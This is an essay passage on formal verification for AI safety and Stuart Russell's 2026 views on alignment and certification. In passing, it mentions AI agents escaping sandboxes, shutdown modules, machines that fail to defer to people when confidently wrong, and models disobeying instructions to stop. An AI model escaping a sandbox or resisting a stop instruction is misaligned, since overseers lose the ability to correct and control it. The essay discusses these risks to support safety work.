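In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Russell, proposed a different kind of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or at least an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

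This asks for much less than a proof of benefit. Harriet doesn't have to explain what makes her life go well, only what Robbie must never do, such as scald a child. It also comes close to the kind of ban Russell rejected in the book because clever machines find loopholes. A proof is stronger than an ordinary ban, since it covers every action the model allows, including ones nobody thought of. Loopholes then remain only where the model is wrong or the specification leaves something out.

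Critics think those two gaps are the whole problem. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model systems like the human body accurately enough, or collect enough data about their current state, for such a proof to strongly guarantee anything about the physical world. Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is conservative, and that many useful tasks are narrow, such as scheduling trains, which doesn't require a model of the human body.

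Improving the model may reduce risk more than strengthening the proof. Suppose a proof limits Robbie's chance of scalding anyone to one in a million per day, provided the model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, in which case the daily risk would be one in a thousand. The overall daily risk could then be about 11 in a million. A proof that reduced the first risk to zero would lower this only to 10 in a million, while halving the chance of a bad model would lower it to about 6 in a million.

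Proofs take much less human effort to produce than they did in 2024. The kind of AI that proved famous conjectures in 2026 can also write proofs in Lean, a language in which a simple program checks every step. By contrast, when Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct, the proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

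Proofs that are easy to produce partly answer Shah's objection. People don't need to know how a trained network thinks if it has to submit its work with a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Robbie could write new software for Harriet's oven and prove that it never turns the heat on above 250°C. If the proof is wrong, the checker rejects the software, whatever Robbie's motives were. Developers could also use checked proofs for the sandboxes that AI agents have escaped from, and for the separate shutdown module that Carey recommended.

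They don't help much with the rest of the problem. Lean can confirm that the oven software responds correctly when the thermometer reads 250, but not that the thermometer works, that 250 was the right limit, or that "the user benefits" in a formal statement means what Harriet would mean by it. Some encryption systems had valid security proofs that didn't account for power consumption, and attackers stole their secret keys by measuring how much power a chip used. Someone still has to choose the definitions, and it may be that only a machine clever enough to write the proof can understand all of them.

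A useful test would be to deploy a system with a machine-checked safety proof on a narrow physical task and pay outsiders to find harmful failures. I expect nearly all the failures would come from wrong assumptions, in which case making such proofs even easier to produce would help little. It would help a lot if most came from software bugs.

### Russell's position in 2026

In 2014 Russell wanted AI that was "provably aligned with human values", a term he now regrets. In October 2026, the week after OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, he discussed alignment with The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* and said of the withdrawal, "I think it's about time". According to InternetUA, he told the programme that people had come to believe the only solution was a machine perfectly aligned with them that knew exactly what they wanted. He called that goal unattainable, and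 also thought it a mistake to treat alignment as something engineers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

This follows from the second principle, though the headline makes it sound like a retreat. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell had already written that people can't necessarily articulate their values and needs, so designers must build technologies that respond to them, "whatever they are". A perfectly aligned machine would have no positive reason to wait for people, because it would have nothing left to learn from them. Russell's machine is supposed to be safe while its knowledge is incomplete, so he doesn't need perfect alignment, and a plan that does need it seems hopeless to him.

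However, as the hotel bookings showed, a machine with imperfect knowledge won't necessarily defer. Deference depends on whether the machine is uncertain about the things it has wrong. If perfect alignment is impossible, every machine will have some errors, and the dangerous ones are those it treats as certain. Russell didn't address that case in his October remarks.

Russell wants governments to require that AI systems be certified as safe before release, however long the proof takes. In September he rejected a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of AI in the way a safety car slows a Formula 1 race. InternetUA, reporting on an article in The Guardian, says Russell compared the proposal to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping to have time to finish the tests.

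A certificate needs a definition of what it certifies, and in 2019 Russell thought nobody had one. In January 2026, he admitted in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* that "safe" is still hard to define for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft. Regulators could start by testing for narrower requirements, such as a limit on how often a model disobeys an instruction to stop. But nobody yet knows what a company would have to submit to come close to proving benefit, so a strict rule requiring such proof would keep the most capable systems off the market indefinitely. Russell seems willing to accept that, since he said that if an aircraft's certification takes more than a year, so be it.
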